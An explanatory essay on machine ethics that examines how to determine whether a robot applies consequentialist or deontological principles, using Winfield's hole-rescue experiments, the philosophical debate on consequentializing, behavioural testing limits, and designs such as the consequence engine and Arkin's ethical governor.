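# How to tell which ethical principles a robot applies, and whether it applies them deterministically and reliably

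## What has to be known about a robot's ethics, and why

Machine ethics is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how to build machines that can take moral considerations into account when they act. It has practical importance when a robot, such as a driverless car or a care robot, can choose between actions that affect people differently. People who rely on such a robot, approve it for use or answer for its conduct have reason to ask which ethical principle governs its choices and whether it applies that principle the same way every time.

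A case in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) illustrates the first question. A person is walking towards a hole in the ground, and a nearby robot has four possible next actions. The robot predicts the outcome of each action for itself and for the person, then rates the danger of each outcome as 0 if safe, 4 for a low-speed collision (unsafe but probably not serious), and 10 for a fall into the hole.

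| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

Winfield and his co-authors gave the robot a simple rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself; otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the person. Here that means going ahead right and colliding with her, because a danger score of 4 is better than 10. Suppose that a second robot has the same sensors and makes the same predictions, but must never collide with a person. This rules out going ahead right, whatever its score. The three remaining actions all end with the person in the hole, so the second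 robot stands still or turns left to keep itself safe. It lets her fall even though it has the same information as the first robot.

In the physical version, the hole was a marked zone in an arena, and a second small wheeled robot played the person. The rescuer intervened by coming close enough to trigger the other robot's obstacle avoidance. Winfield (2025) noted in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that the score of 4 therefore stood for an avoided collision in practice. He also wrote that no ethical robots yet existed outside research.

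### Consequentialism and deontology

The first robot follows a consequentialist principle and the second a deontological one. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, and the classic utilitarians measured outcomes by total pleasure minus total pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, they held that even a promise matters only through the effects of keeping or breaking it. Deontology is the view that duties or rules require some acts and forbid others, even when breaking them would have a better outcome. In a standard case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. If nothing else is at stake, consequentialism requires the killing, whereas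 familiar forms of deontology forbid it. Some theories are hybrids, such as threshold deontology, in which a rule binds until the consequences of keeping it become dire enough. Others are neither, such as virtue ethics, which focuses on assessing a person's character.

Knowing that a robot weighs outcomes or follows rules is not enough to predict what it will do. A robot that weighs outcomes acts on scores its designers chose. If the walker is frail and the designers rate a collision at 10, all four actions become equally bad for her, and under the published rule the first robot then looks after its own safety, as the second one does. A rule-following robot's behavior depends on its rules and their order of priority. In the hole scenario, a ban on colliding with people conflicts with a duty to rescue them, so the robot's action depends on which of the two ranks higher.

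It is also easy to apply the wrong label. Winfield and his co-authors compared their robot's rule to the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. That law is framed as a duty, but the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the paper and classed the robot as consequentialist, as Winfield reported in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). Her reading fits the mechanism better, since the rule compares only predicted outcomes. She could consult the published rule, but someone who saw only the robot's movements might not be able to tell which principle it applied.

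### The argument from trust

In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino (2016) argued that people can trust an autonomous robot only if they know which ethical principles it applies and know that it applies them deterministically and predictably. They expected robots to take on more tasks that affect people's safety, health and lives, so people would need confidence that the robots obey ethical principles correctly. That confidence comes from repeated good experience of a robot's decisions and from being able to predict those decisions beforehand and explain them afterwards.

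Much of the case for knowing a robot's ethics depends on the need to explain its decisions. Alaieri and Vellino imagine a robot that calculates the consequences of many options and picks the morally best action. A human who cannot do the same calculation may conclude that the robot acted wrongly. Unless she knows its reasons, she cannot tell a correct decision from a mistake, so she has no grounds for trusting the robot even when it is right. Alaieri and Vellino also require an ethical robot's actions to result from a process that obliges it to perform them. This matters practically as well as philosophically, because if a robot has avoided harm by luck, there is no assurance that it will do so again.

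A robot that learns from its own experience makes both conditions harder to meet. If it can revise how it generates options or calculates consequences, the principle its makers described at delivery may not be the one it applies a year later. Its behaviour also becomes harder to foresee. Alaieri and Vellino illustrate this with software rather than robots. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, adapted to the messages it received on Twitter, and users soon pushed it into racist and sexist remarks that its programmers had not predicted. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go largely from human games, played the champion Lee Sedol and made errors and brilliant moves that its developers found hard to explain.

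The claim that people can trust a robot *only* on these terms is probably too strong. Patients trust surgeons without knowing which moral theory they hold. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) observes that societies license and certify people who are in a position to do harm. A robot with a long record of good decisions might earn confidence in a similar way. But an examiner can assume that a trainee surgeon has common sense, while a machine has none unless somebody supplies it. The paper cites a thought experiment about an agent that is unsure whether the ethical course is to kill people or to bake them a cake. A good record in tested situations is therefore weaker evidence about a robot than about a person. Unless people know which principle a robot applies, they have little reason to trust it beyond the cases somebody has tried.

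Different people need to know a robot's ethics for different reasons. According to Charisi and colleagues, engineers must find remaining faults, users and owners want a robot to respect the norms they follow themselves, and regulators and insurers need to know where liability lies. They add that the ethical theory that is easiest to implement may not be the one the public trusts most, and give utilitarian driverless cars as an example. UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019) adds operators to these groups because they should be able to understand and manage the systems they are responsible for.

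### Where a principle enters a decision

A robot's decision procedure is the computation that chooses its action from those available, based on what the robot perceives. Alaieri and Vellino make this procedure part of a five-stage model, which applies to the hole scenario as follows.

1. The robot obtains information: the positions of the person, the hole and itself.
2. It analyses the information. It classes the moving object as a person and works out that her path leads to the hole.
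3. It generates alternatives, here the four actions with their predicted outcomes.
4. It selects one of them.
5. It acts, by driving its wheels.

The robot applies its ethical theory at the fourth stage, when it evaluates each alternative. Both robots in the hole scenario could share the other four stages. At the fourth, one would compare scores and the other would rule out every alternative that involves a collision.

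In practice the boundary is less clear. Alaieri and Vellino themselves allow for rules that stop a robot from even considering certain alternatives, and such rules apply at the third stage. If a rule of this kind excluded collisions, an engineer who inspected only the selection step would find no ban on them, although the robot never collides. Designers can also make moral choices at the second stage. Charisi and colleagues point out that designers must configure every learning system to use some features of its data and ignore others. A designer who has a system consider the consequences of an action and ignore the motive behind it has already, in part, chosen a moral theory.

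Errors in the early stages can also look like ethical errors. Suppose the outcome-weighing robot mistakes the walker for rolling luggage. It stands still, she falls, and a bystander might well think the robot has a rule against collisions. In fact, it applied its usual principle to a false description of the scene. Establishing how a robot applied its principle on a given occasion therefore requires knowing what it perceived, which options it considered and how it chose. The 2014 experiments largely avoided this problem because an external tracking system supplied the robots' positions and the experimenters told the rescuer where the hole was.

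### Top-down and bottom-up designs

The principle at the selection stage may come from a programmer or from training. *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) called these approaches top-down and bottom-up. In a top-down design, programmers turn an explicit moral theory into an algorithm, as Winfield and his co-authors did with their rule. In a bottom-up design, engineers train or evolve a system until its behaviour resembles morally good human behaviour. (Winfield's 2025 lecture uses the two labels the other way round.) This distinction is independent of the one between moral theories, because a programmer can write either a scoring rule or a prohibition, and training may instil something close to either.

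Alaieri and Vellino describe three forms of bottom-up design. A robot may develop its own way of selecting actions by trial and error; its engineers may train it on pre-established moral rules, for instance with pairs of situations and correct responses; or it may keep learning from experience while some fixed principles constrain it. Each produces a learned controller, a decision procedure that comes at least partly from training instead of explicit rules. Neural networks and language models are the main examples today, though most evidence about their moral choices comes from text or simulation rather than physical robots.

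A top-down design makes it easier to know which principle a robot applies. Its makers choose the ethical theory before the robot goes into use and the theory then stays fixed, so engineers can verify it in advance, as Charisi and colleagues note. However, the makers must reduce broad moral guidelines to one clear interpretation and write in by hand any common sense the robot will need. A learned controller may cope better with situations that nobody listed, but Charisi and colleagues describe it as a black box that succeeds most of the time, without a guarantee and without showing why. In 2017 they thought this would probably rule out such methods for critical systems. The UK-RAS paper also lists the verification of deep neural networks among the barriers to assuring robots, because these networks do not display what they have learned in a form people can understand.

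Learning does not always make a robot's ethics opaque, however. Charisi and colleagues cite a program by Michael and Susan Anderson that extracted an explicit rule from a collection of moral dilemmas. Each dilemma compared two actions, with whole-number ratings for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. The program could explain a judgement by pointing to the cases it had learned from. So it matters whether a robot learned its ethics, how it did so, and in what form it stores the result.

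Alaieri and Vellino recommend a hybrid. Well-defined rules would predictably prevent catastrophic failures, and within those limits the robot could learn from its mistakes and calculate consequences. Only part of the robot's ethics would then be open to inspection. A year later, Charisi and colleagues knew of no hybrid ethical reasoner that anyone had built.

### Determinism, predictability, consistency and reliability

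Determinism, predictability, consistency and reliability are four separate properties, though people often treat them as much the same.

A robot is deterministic if the same internal state and the same input always produce the same action. It is predictable if an observer can say in advance what it will do. Determinism depends only on the machine, but predictability also depends on what the observer knows and can work out, so even a program with no random steps may be too complicated for anyone to predict. A robot that learns can remain deterministic, although Alaieri and Vellino worry that learning may make its behaviour non-deterministic. If it learns something on Tuesday, it may treat a walker differently on Wednesday than it did on Monday because its internal state has changed. Anyone who knew the robot only on Monday will then find it harder to predict.

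A robot is consistent if it reaches the same verdict under its principle (that an act is permitted, forbidden or obligatory) in all cases that are alike in every morally relevant respect. A deterministic robot can still be very inconsistent. For example, it might always rescue walkers in dark coats and never those in light ones. Reliability is the probability that the robot acts on its principle correctly over the situations it will meet. It depends on the sensors and motors as well as the reasoning, and it can only be stated for some range of situations.

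The hole-scenario robot chose its actions by a fixed method but was still unreliable. When it had only one robot playing a person to save, it succeeded in every run. Its builders then sent two such robots towards the hole at once and kept the same selection method, whose published description contains no random step. Winfield (2014) reported that in 33 runs the robot saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although there was clearly time to save one. The robots never started from exactly the same positions at exactly the same moment, so the input differed slightly from run to run. The rescuer also recalculated every half second, and in the failed runs it set off towards one robot, switched to the other and reached neither in time.

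## Why behaviour alone may not reveal the principle

If a robot stands still while a person walks into a hole, an observer can't tell from that alone whether it follows a rule against colliding with people or weighs outcomes, with a collision scored by its designers as far worse than a fall. Moral philosophers know the general problem that, for almost any rule about how to act, there is a possible ranking of outcomes that permits and forbids the same acts.

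### Turning a rule into a ranking

Philosophers call this technique consequentializing. It keeps the consequentialist test of comparing outcomes but changes which outcomes count as better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a religious theory on which acts are right when they accord with God's will, and God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. Its consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which she breaks one. Both theories forbid lying, the religious one because God wills that people not lie, and its counterpart because an outcome in which the agent lies ranks below one in which she keeps all the commandments.

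The same method works for many other theories. A ranking that places the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every available act it forbids matches the theory's verdicts by construction.

Consequentializing works only if an outcome includes the act itself. In everyday speech, the consequences of a lie come after it, such as a false belief or a loss of trust. *Going Algorithmic*, a book chapter on the technique, explains that consequentializers count everything that would be true if the agent acted, including the fact that she lied.

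The ranking often also has to differ from agent to agent. Suppose Abe can keep his promise, or break it and so prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. According to common-sense morality, he should keep it. But if all broken promises are equally bad, one is better than two, so he should break it. *Going Algorithmic* explains why giving Abe's promise more weight does not solve the problem. If Abe's promise outweighs the others in a ranking that everyone shares, Bert should break his own promise whenever that would help Abe keep his. But according to common-sense morality, Bert should keep his own promise too. Consequentializers therefore give each agent a separate ranking, in which his own broken promises are worse than other people's.

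The general claim, which the philosopher James Dreier calls the extensional equivalence thesis, is that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. Douglas Portmore defends much the same claim. The translation also works in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory, on which acts are right if they show proper respect for humanity. One assumes that an act shows such respect exactly when it maximises pleasure minus pain. So a matching ranking proves only that a rule-following robot's verdicts fit both descriptions, not that the robot is really a consequentialist.

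### Raising the stakes

Two imaginary robots illustrate the limits of testing. Robot D has a rule never to collide with a person. Among the actions without a collision, it takes the one that leads to the fewest falls. Robot C has no such rule. It adds up the harm that each action would lead to and takes the action with the lowest total. Its designers scored each collision it has with a person at 1000 and each fall at 10.

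In the hole scenario, a tester who puts fewer than 100 people at risk will not see robots C and D behave differently. With one walker, robot C can collide with her, for a total of 1000, or let her fall, for a total of 10. It lets her fall, and so does robot D. If one collision would save fifty walkers, robot C still lets them fall, because the falls total only 500, and robot D does the same. At 100 falls the two totals are equal. At 101, the falls total 1010, so robot C collides, while robot D still does not.

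A single test at 101 falls isn't conclusive either. If the robot avoids the collision, its collision score can't be 1000, but it could be 10,000, in which case the robot would keep avoiding collisions until one could prevent more than 1000 falls. In general, if a robot lets *N* people fall rather than collide, the tester can exclude every collision score below 10 × *N* but none above it.

An outcome-weighing robot can match robot D at any stakes only if no number of falls adds up to one collision. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes the counterpart of an absolute ban as giving the forbidden act infinite disvalue. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes Dreier's alternative, which gives the forbidden act "lexical" priority. A robot built this way would compare actions by their collisions first and consider falls only to break a tie. In practice a finite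 score is often enough. In a building that holds 40 people, any collision score above 400 produces the same behaviour as a ban, and some real robots use weights that reproduce a strict priority in this way.

Suppose the robot does collide at 101 falls. It does not have robot D's rule, but it might have another one. Schroeder reports a suggestion by the philosopher Frances Kamm that the limits of a rule can be part of its content. For example, if killing is permissible only to save at least 50 lives, the rule can be an absolute ban on killing to save fewer than 50. Similarly, a robot could have the rule "never collide unless this prevents more than 100 falls". The test shows how many falls it takes to justify a collision, but not whether the robot calculates a total or checks an exception.

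Tests with other harms would help distinguish the sum from the rule. If the robot also trades collisions against burns, cuts and combinations of them, always at rates that fit a single set of scores, the rule needs more and more exceptions to match its choices, and the sum becomes the simpler hypothesis. This is good evidence for the sum, though the rule would still fit with enough exceptions.

### Preventing other robots' collisions

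Another way to separate the hypotheses, besides raising the stakes, is to test a case where the robot can prevent two other robots from each colliding with a person, but only by colliding with someone itself. Robot D does not collide. A robot with a neutral penalty, which scores every collision at 1000 whichever robot causes it, would collide, because its own collision totals 1000 and inaction totals 2000. The test therefore separates a rule from a neutral penalty.

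The test does not distinguish a rule from an agent-relative penalty, which falls mainly on the robot's own collisions. Robot C has such a penalty. If it scores another robot's collision at 10, the same as a fall, it compares a penalty of 1000 for colliding with 20 for not colliding, and does not collide. It then behaves the same as robot D unless colliding once would prevent more than 100 collisions by other robots.

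Another, less obvious neutral ranking treats this particular machine's collisions as especially bad for everyone. To rule it out, the tester needs a second robot with the same program, placed where it must either collide or let the first robot collide. Under this ranking, the second robot should collide, since the first robot's collision is worse. If each robot instead avoids its own collision at the other's expense, no single ranking fits both, just as no shared ranking could require both Abe and Bert to keep their own promises.

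### Brown's limits

Brown argues that some theories have no consequentialist counterpart. He counts a theory as consequentialist if exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds fits its verdicts, meaning that in every choice the permitted acts are all and only those whose outcomes rank highest. A ranking is complete if it compares any two worlds, and transitive if *x* is at least as good as *z* whenever *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *z*. Brown deliberately made this definition easy to satisfy. It constrains only a theory's verdicts and does not require that acts be right *because* their outcomes are best.

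He then proves that a theory meets the definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

- **Agent neutrality:** given the same set of possible outcomes, the theory permits the same ones whoever is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** in every choice, the theory permits at least one option.
- **Dominance:** if the theory permits *x* and forbids *y* in one choice, it forbids *y* in every other choice that includes *x*.

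A rule that each robot must avoid its own collisions violates agent neutrality. A consequentialist can reply by giving each robot its own ranking of outcomes, as consequentializers did for Abe and Bert. Brown objects that the verdicts then fix how each agent ranks her own options but not how an outcome for one agent compares with an outcome for another. Many overall rankings fit the verdicts equally well, so there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. Dreier and Portmore count agent-relative rankings as consequentialist, so the dispute is partly about what "consequentialist" means. Under either definition, a robot with an agent-relative ranking can behave exactly like one with a rule, so a tester may be unable to tell them apart by their behaviour.

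Dilemmas violate the second condition. If robot D is moving through a crowd and every available action, including braking, will end in a collision, its rule forbids them all. But a transitive ranking of finitely many options has at least one at the top, so it always permits something. Consequentializers have answered this in two ways. Dreier argues that theories which allow such dilemmas are implausible, so the thesis need not cover them. Martin Peterson proposes a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every option then loses to another, so all three are forbidden. Brown's definition requires a transitive ranking, so it excludes this one.

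A tester could probably never observe this difference in a robot. A robot's decision procedure has to return some action, so the designers of robot D would need to add a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible. The tester would see the robot brake, but not that its rule had forbidden every option, including braking. A ranking with braking at the top would explain the same behaviour.

Brown's main example of a theory that violates dominance is satisficing utilitarianism, on which an option is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. Suppose three options produce 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being. The threshold is 96, which is 80 per cent of 120, so the theory permits the options worth 100 and 120 and forbids the one worth 80. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold drops to 80 and the theory permits the options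 worth 100 and 80. No fixed ranking can produce both results, because the theory forbids the option worth 80 in the first choice and permits it in the second, although the option worth 100 is available both times.

A tester could look for this pattern by adding and removing options, but behaviour reveals even less about a principle than a full list of verdicts would. Brown's conditions concern every option a theory permits, and the tester sees only the one the robot takes. If it takes 100 in the first choice and 80 in the second, it might be satisficing, or it might rank the two options equally and have picked a different one each time. Repeating the test won't help if the robot is deterministic, because it will make the same choices again.

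### Which properties matter, and how they matter

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, describe a moral theory in more detail than a ranking does, by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given situation and how those properties weigh against each other. Let *N*(*x*, *K*) be the set of relevant properties that option *x* has in situation *K*. The theory permits *x* if *N*(*x*, *K*) weighs at least as much as *N*(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*. For utilitarianism, the only relevant property of an option is the total welfare it produces, and a higher total outweighs a lower one.

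Some properties, such as how many people die, depend only on the option, while others also depend on features of the situation, such as who is choosing or what else is available. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if only the first kind ever matters.

They apply this to a well-known case by the philosopher Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people but offers to spare the rest if Jim kills one of them. Under a theory that minimises deaths, only the number of deaths matters, and that number is a property of the option, so Jim should accept. Under a theory that forbids killing, it also matters whether the chooser does the killing. If the captain kills the ten, the chooser does the killing when the captain is choosing but not when Jim is. Jim should therefore decline under this theory, which counts as non-consequentialist because it depends on who is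 choosing.

Robots C and D both consider falls and the chooser's own collisions, and differ only in how they weigh them. Robot C treats one collision as equal to 100 falls, while robot D treats a collision as worse than any number of falls. Both are non-consequentialist under Dietrich and List's definition, because "the chooser collides" depends on who is choosing. On that definition, only a version of robot C whose penalty did not depend on who is choosing would count as consequentialist, whereas Dreier and Portmore would count robot C as consequentialist as it stands. To predict what a robot will do, it is therefore more useful to know which properties it considers and at what rate it trades them than whether it is labelled consequentialist.

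Even a complete list of verdicts may not answer those questions. Dietrich and List show that the same verdicts often fit more than one combination of properties and weights. Take ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests. One version holds that Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Bob's welfare matters when Bob chooses. Another holds that the chooser's welfare matters every time. Both give identical verdicts. Dietrich and List prove that for any theory in which different properties matter in different situations, another theory with a constant list of relevant properties gives the same verdicts. An observer therefore cannot tell from verdicts alone whether a robot applies one standard everywhere or switches standards between places such as a hospital and a street.

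Verdicts can still exclude some theories. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest never takes the biggest slice of cake. If she is offered a big, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium or the small one. If she is offered just the medium and the small, she may take only the small one. No single ranking of the slices fits these verdicts, since it would have to place the medium slice both equal to the small one and below it.

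A consequentializer can get round this by describing the options differently. "A medium slice when there is a bigger one on the table" and "a medium slice when there isn't" become separate options. If every option includes its whole situation, no option occurs twice, and some ranking will fit any set of verdicts. Dietrich and List prove this, but they consider such a ranking uninformative because it only repeats the verdicts. Testers therefore need to decide in advance which features count as part of an outcome, because otherwise no behaviour could count against the hypothesis that the robot weighs outcomes.

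### Adding risk

The tests so far assume that the robot knows the outcome of each action, but a robot near people rarely does. Brown leaves probabilities out for simplicity. Dietrich and List include them by treating an option as a lottery, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

Suppose that a manoeuvre is certain to prevent one fall but has a probability *p* of causing a collision. For robot C, the expected harm of the manoeuvre is 1000 × *p*, and the harm of doing nothing is 10, so it carries out the manoeuvre if *p* is below 0.01. Robot D's rule, "never collide", does not settle what to do, because it covers collisions but not chances of collision. Schroeder quotes defenders of consequentializing who similarly say that deontology in general has no clear-cut way to treat acts with uncertain results. Robot D needs an additional rule, and several are possible.

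- It could rule out any action with some chance of a collision. Near people it might then be unable to do anything, since almost every movement carries a small risk. An infinite collision score has the same effect, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinite.
- It could choose the action with the lowest chance of a collision and consider falls only to break ties. It would then still be able to act in a crowd, but it would never accept extra risk to prevent a fall.
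- It could permit any action whose chance of a collision is below a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.01, it would do the same as robot C in this test.

The tester can distinguish robot C's rule from a fixed limit by changing the number of falls the robot could prevent. Robot C accepts a risk of up to 0.02 to prevent two falls and up to 0.5 to prevent fifty, whereas a fixed limit stays at 0.01.

A tester can also use risk to measure a large penalty without a large crowd. Suppose a robot minimises expected harm and gives a fall a score of 10. If it accepts a 0.005 chance of a collision to prevent one fall, its collision score can be no higher than 2000. If it also lets 50 people fall rather than cause a collision, the score must be at least 500. The tester must know the robot's own estimate of the risk, because the robot acts on that estimate even when it is wrong.

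Some philosophers consequentialize rules to deal with risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar rewrites his own deontological theory as a ranking so that he can apply decision theory to it when information is incomplete. A robot designer could do the same, and the robot would then calculate expected harm in order to follow a rule.

### What a finite set of tests can exclude

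The table compares robots C and D with a version of robot C that scores every robot's collisions at 1000.

| Test | C, neutral penalty | C, penalty on its own collisions | D, never collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One collision would prevent 1 fall | Does not collide | Does not collide | Does not collide |
| One collision would prevent 101 falls | Collides | Collides | Does not collide |
| One collision would prevent 2 by other robots | Collides | Does not collide | Does not collide |
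| A 0.005 risk of collision would prevent 1 fall | Takes the risk | Takes the risk | Depends on its added rule |

Tests like these can exclude any hypothesis specific enough to predict a different action. They can rule out robot D's absolute ban, a neutral penalty of 1000, or any finite penalty below a certain size. Perception errors can still mislead the tester, because a robot that fails to detect most of a crowd of 101 people will look more averse to collisions than it is.

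No finite set of tests can exclude a penalty just large enough to have made no difference so far, a rule with an exception for a case nobody has tried, or a ranking that puts collisions strictly first. Even infinitely many tests could not exclude the ranking if it matched robot D's rule in every possible case, including how each handles risk. The same limits apply to a learned controller, such as a language model that answers a set of moral dilemmas. More tests narrow the range of principles that fit, but they cannot reduce it to one. It is still reasonable to favour a simple principle that has survived many attempts to refute it.

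### Whether the remaining difference matters

Many philosophers object that a theory can match another's verdicts and still explain them wrongly. W. D. Ross argued that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad only because it is wrong, whereas a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts has to say that it is wrong because it is bad. Dreier replies that theories that give the same verdicts in every possible case differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

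Schroeder finds this unconvincing and explains why with Robert Nozick's example of a theory that maximises happiness but forbids sacrificing human beings for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and a gain to one creature can make up for a loss to another, whereas the ban only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. It seems reasonable to say that the theory contains two different considerations, even if someone can combine them in one ranking. The same is true of robot D, which counts falls but does not weigh collisions against them.

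Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, goes further and denies that the verdicts match. He reads Aristotle and Kant as making some verdicts depend on the agent's reason for acting. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee. A virtuous customer also pays, but only she does so for the right reasons, so only she acts justly. A ranking that covers only what people do would miss this difference, and so would someone who saw only the payments. Alaieri and Vellino raise a similar objection to robots that avoid harm only by luck.

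Someone who only needs to predict what a robot will do may not care which principle it applies. If two principles lead to the same action in every situation the robot will meet, they lead to the same predictions. Dietrich and List compare this attitude with instrumentalism in the philosophy of science, the view that a theory is a tool for predicting observations. A worker in a building with 40 people needs to know that the robot will not run into her, and she can be equally sure of this with robot C or robot D. She can use whichever description is easier to work with.

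The opposite answer is that the principle matters for predicting behaviour in cases not yet observed. Dreier's argument applies to theories that agree in every possible case, whereas tests establish agreement only in the cases tried. Robots C and D may behave identically in the building but differently in a packed stadium. They may also start to behave differently when something inside them changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with the example of a believer who holds that acts are right when God wills them, and that God wills whatever produces the most pleasure. She agrees with a utilitarian about every act, but if she came to believe that God willed cruelty, she would have to call cruelty right.

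This second answer seems stronger for most robots, because few stay in one place with the same software for their whole working lives. Suppose an update raises the score of a fall from 10 to 50. Robot D still avoids every collision, but Robot C will now collide with one person to prevent 21 falls. That many falls could occur even in the building with 40 people, and the tests from before the update would not have revealed this change in Robot C's behaviour.

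## Reading the principle from a robot's program

Anyone who can read the programs of robots C and D can tell them apart without a crowd of 101 people, because robot C's program contains scores and a sum, while robot D's contains a ban. If an update changes a score, the reader can see the new number in the program. This works only when programmers have written out the decision procedure explicitly and the reader knows which lines matter.

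Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes an ethical reasoner as a function that takes a situation, a set of possible actions and an ethical encoding, and returns the actions it recommends or allows. The encoding is a set of rules or utilities (numbers for how good or bad something is). In theory, the people affected can check the encoding and approve it. But the encoding alone rarely shows whether a robot is consequentialist or deontological. For example, "Killing is worse than lying" could become two bans, an order of priority or a pair of penalties, depending on the mechanism that applies it.

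### The consequence engine

The outcome-weighing robot in the hole scenario uses a consequence engine, a component that simulates each available action, scores the predicted outcomes and filters the actions by score. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine in a small special-purpose language, partly so that they could prove things about it. The engine takes as input the actions open to the robot, a severity for each kind of outcome, and an order of precedence among types of actor, which here puts humans before robots.

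1. Simulate every action and record what happens to each type of actor, for example that a human falls into the hole.
2. Take the first type in the order. For each action, add up the severities of all outcomes for actors of that type.
3. Keep the actions with the lowest sum and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next type, using only the actions that remain.

Let *S*(*a*, *h*) be the sum of severities that action *a* produces for actors of type *h*. The filter for one type is then

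*F*(*h*, *A*) = { *a* in *A* : *S*(*a*, *h*) ≤ *S*(*a′*, *h*) for every other *a′* in *A* }

and the engine returns *F*(robot, *F*(human, *A*)). If several actions remain, another part of the program picks the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

In the hole scenario, the sum for humans is 4 for moving ahead right and 10 for each of the other three actions. The first pass keeps only ahead right, so the second pass has nothing to remove, and the robot collides with the walker. If robots came first in the order, the first pass would keep moving ahead left and standing still, which both score 0 for the robot. The second pass would also keep both, because the walker falls either way.

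The engine is consequentialist because its filter compares actions only by their predicted outcomes. The program has no rule against colliding with people and treats a collision only as an outcome with a severity of 4. Because the engine adds up harm across all humans, it would collide with two people to stop a third from falling (8 against 10), but not with three people to stop a fourth from falling (12 against 10).

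Strict priority for humans is better described as a limit on trade-offs within a consequentialist theory than as a rule, although it resembles one. If one action bumps a person and the other sends the robot into the hole, the engine sacrifices the robot, and it would sacrifice any number of robots. Dennis and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a designer might want a robot to move slightly too close to somebody if that saved it from destruction. The theory is consequentialist because the order ranks victims rather than acts. This produces a complete ranking of outcomes, first by harm to humans and then by harm to robots, and the robot takes the top-ranked action even if that means colliding with someone. Robot D also refuses certain trades, but it does so to avoid collisions of its own. Strict priority would become agent-relative too if designers used the order to single out the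 robot itself. They could do this because the language allows a type with only one member, so "this robot" could be ranked separately from "other robots".

In a passage quoted by Robohub, Rebecca Reilly-Cooper qualified her judgement that the robot is consequentialist. She wrote that any plausible moral theory has to pay some attention to consequences, so the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration. Her label describes what the engine computes, and she did not say that the robot could choose the right action all things considered.

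The program that ran on the robots in 2014 was harder to read because it had no precedence list. It gave each action a single score, a weighted sum of progress towards the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the others and closeness to them. Dennis and colleagues point out that suitable weights reproduce strict priority, and that the 2014 team chose such weights. Suppose one action bumps a person (scored 4) and another drops the robot into the hole (scored 10). If harm to humans has a weight of 1, the robot bumps the person. If the weight is 3, the bump counts as 12 and the robot falls into the hole instead. With one person and one robot, any weight above 2.5 gives the person strict priority. To find such a priority, a reader has to compare the smallest possible difference in one term with the largest possible difference in another.

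One term in the original sum favoured actions that moved the rescuer towards another robot when the simulation showed that robot in danger. The term did not measure harm. Winfield and colleagues say that it was not strictly necessary but significantly improved reaction times. Somebody who read only that line of the program might mistake it for a duty to approach people in danger.

### Arkin's ethical governor

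Winfield wrote in 2015 that it was much harder to see how to build a robot with deontological ethics than one with consequentialist ethics. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already designed a partly deontological system. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes an ethical governor for armed military robots, which checks proposed actions against ethical constraints and blocks those that violate them. They built a prototype in simulation.

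The governor receives a proposed use of lethal force from the robot's controller, along with statements about the situation that another component derives from sensor data and mission information. It compares these with stored constraints, each of which has a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin and a logical formula. One prohibition from the laws of war protects cultural property. Its formula is true when the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The governor checks the constraints in order if someone has authorised lethal force and taken responsibility for it, and if military necessity exists.

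1. If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, it does not fire.
2. If any prohibition is true of the proposed action, it does not fire.
3. If no obligation to fire is true, it does not fire.
4. It searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. If none is proportionate to the military necessity, it does not fire.

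The second check is deontological, because any prohibition that is true of the action blocks it, and the program never weighs the prohibition against a benefit. The fourth check, the proportionality calculation, is consequentialist. Arkin and colleagues classify them similarly, calling the laws of war rights-based and the proportionality calculation utilitarian. The calculation starts only if no prohibition has ruled out the action, so no military advantage, however large, can justify a prohibited shot. If the calculation came first and could override a prohibition, the same two components would make the robot consequentialist.

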